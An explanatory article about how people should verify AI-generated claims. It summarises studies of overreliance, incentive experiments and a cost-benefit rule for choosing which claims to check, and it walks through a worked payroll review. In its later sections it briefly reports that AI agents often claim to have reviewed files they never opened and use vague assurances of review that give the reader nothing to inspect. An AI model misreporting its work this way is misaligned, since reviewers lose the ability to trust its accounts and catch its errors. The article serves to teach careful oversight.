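| Claims the AI got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

Overall, people did as well with the explanations as with the passages, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the AI was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything wrong.

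Today's models are right more often than GPT-3.5, which makes their explanations more useful. With the rates in the table, people judge claims more accurately with explanations than with passages as long as the AI is right about more than 70% of the claims. If it were right about 95% of them, people would judge 84% correctly with explanations and 78% with passages, but those reading explanations would still miss about two-thirds of the AI's errors. Someone checking trivia may accept that risk to save time, but someone checking a drug dose should read the source.

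Si and colleagues also showed readers two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Readers then relied less on wrong explanations, probably because they no longer had a single verdict to copy. But they were no more accurate than people who read the passages.

One of the two explanations always had to support the wrong side, sometimes with very poor arguments. For example, one true claim was that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. The argument against it was that Neptune had 14. Giving people both the passages and a one-sided explanation was no better than giving them the passages alone.

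### Paying people to be right

People might check more carefully if mistakes had consequences for them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, with five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose an AI model that got almost all the questions wrong, although stronger models answered many correctly.

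In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of one of these experiments, which had 843 participants. Those playing for money saw a reminder of the stakes with every question.

| | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
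| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice less often, about 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. In another experiment, the share of right answers among people with AI rose from 10% to 17%, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Based on the figures in the table, people without AI lost an average of half a cent per question, while people with AI lost 6 cents and would have done better to decline every question.

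The advice was almost always wrong, so people could do better just by ignoring it. The experiments therefore don't show that money helps people tell good advice from bad, and money might make them reject good answers from a mostly reliable AI. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers. A practical lesson for managers of reviewers is to accept "I couldn't confirm this" as a verdict, since people rarely volunteer it once an AI has supplied an answer.

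### Deciding which claims to check

Nobody has time to check every claim in a long report. A reviewer can compare the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent, using four estimates:

- p, the probability that the claim is wrong
- c, the chance that the check would catch the error
- L, the loss if the error goes unnoticed
- k, the cost of the check

Without a check, the average loss is p × L. With a check, the reviewer pays k and still loses p × (1 − c) × L on average, because some errors slip through. The check is therefore worthwhile when

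p × c × L > k

This assumes that catching the error prevents the whole loss and that the check never makes the reviewer reject a correct claim.

Checking a legal citation can easily pay for itself. *GauntletScore* mentions a California appeals court that penalised an attorney $5,000 for citing a case that doesn't exist. If looking up a case costs $10 of the attorney's time and always exposes a fake, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a fake is above 0.2%. Courts are beginning to require such checks. In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a human to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

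The probability of error is harder to estimate. *GauntletScore* cites a test from October 2026 in which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a document they were given. Newer models were not always better. These rates are for whole summaries, so the risk for a single claim should usually be lower. The risk may be higher when an agent describes its own work. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claim to have reviewed files they never opened.

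### A worked review

Suppose a firm with 40 employees asks an AI agent whether to change its payroll software. The agent returns eight tidy pages recommending the change, and the office manager has an afternoon to review them.

Before reading the report, the manager lists what would make the recommendation wrong. The old supplier might charge an exit fee, the employee records might not transfer, or the new software might not handle taxes for three employees who live in another state. Because the manager writes the list first, the checks don't depend on what the report covers, and the manager notices that it never mentions out-of-state taxes. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for starting with the task. It found that people who were less influenced by an AI's errors tended to read the task carefully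 at the beginning, though they may simply have been more careful people.

The manager then reduces the report to plain claims. The agent wrote, "After a thorough review of the contract, we can confirm that the firm is free to leave at no cost before 31 March." The manager writes, "No exit fee before 31 March." The rest of the sentence mentions a review but gives the reader nothing to inspect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) calls such wording a "verification signifier" and distinguishes it from material that a reader can inspect, such as a link to the contract clause.

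Next, the manager ranks the claims by how much an error would cost and estimates the other numbers. Three of the claims look like this:

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Chance the check catches the error | Loss if wrong | Average loss prevented | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit fee before 31 March | 10% | 95% | $24,000 | $2,280 | $30 |
| All employee records will transfer | 30% | 80% | $5,000 | $1,200 | $200 |
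| The payroll software market grew 11% last year | 20% | 70% | $50 | $7 | $15 |

The manager should read the contract and run a trial transfer on a copy of the records. The decision doesn't depend on the market figure, so tracing it isn't worth $15 and the manager can delete it.

The market figure is twice as likely to be wrong as the claim about the exit fee, so a manager who followed an accurate confidence indicator would check the market figure first. The indicator measures only the chance of error, not the loss an error would cause.

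These estimates are rough, but the manager can see how much that matters by calculating how likely an error must be to justify each check. Dividing the cost of the check by c × L gives about 0.13% for the exit fee, 5% for the records and 43% for the market figure. The manager doesn't need to know whether the chance of an exit fee is 5% or 20%, since reading the contract is worthwhile either way.

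The manager could also ask the agent whether it is sure the records will transfer. If asking costs $1 and exposes 5% of such errors, it prevents an average loss of $75 and satisfies the rule. But a reassuring reply would lower the chance of a failed transfer only from 30% to about 29%, so the trial transfer would still be worth running.

Suppose the manager reads the contract and finds that the firm had to give notice 90 days before 31 March, and that deadline has passed. The agent may have misread other parts of the contract too, so the manager should treat every claim based on the contract as more likely to be wrong. Some checks that weren't worth making earlier may be worth making now.
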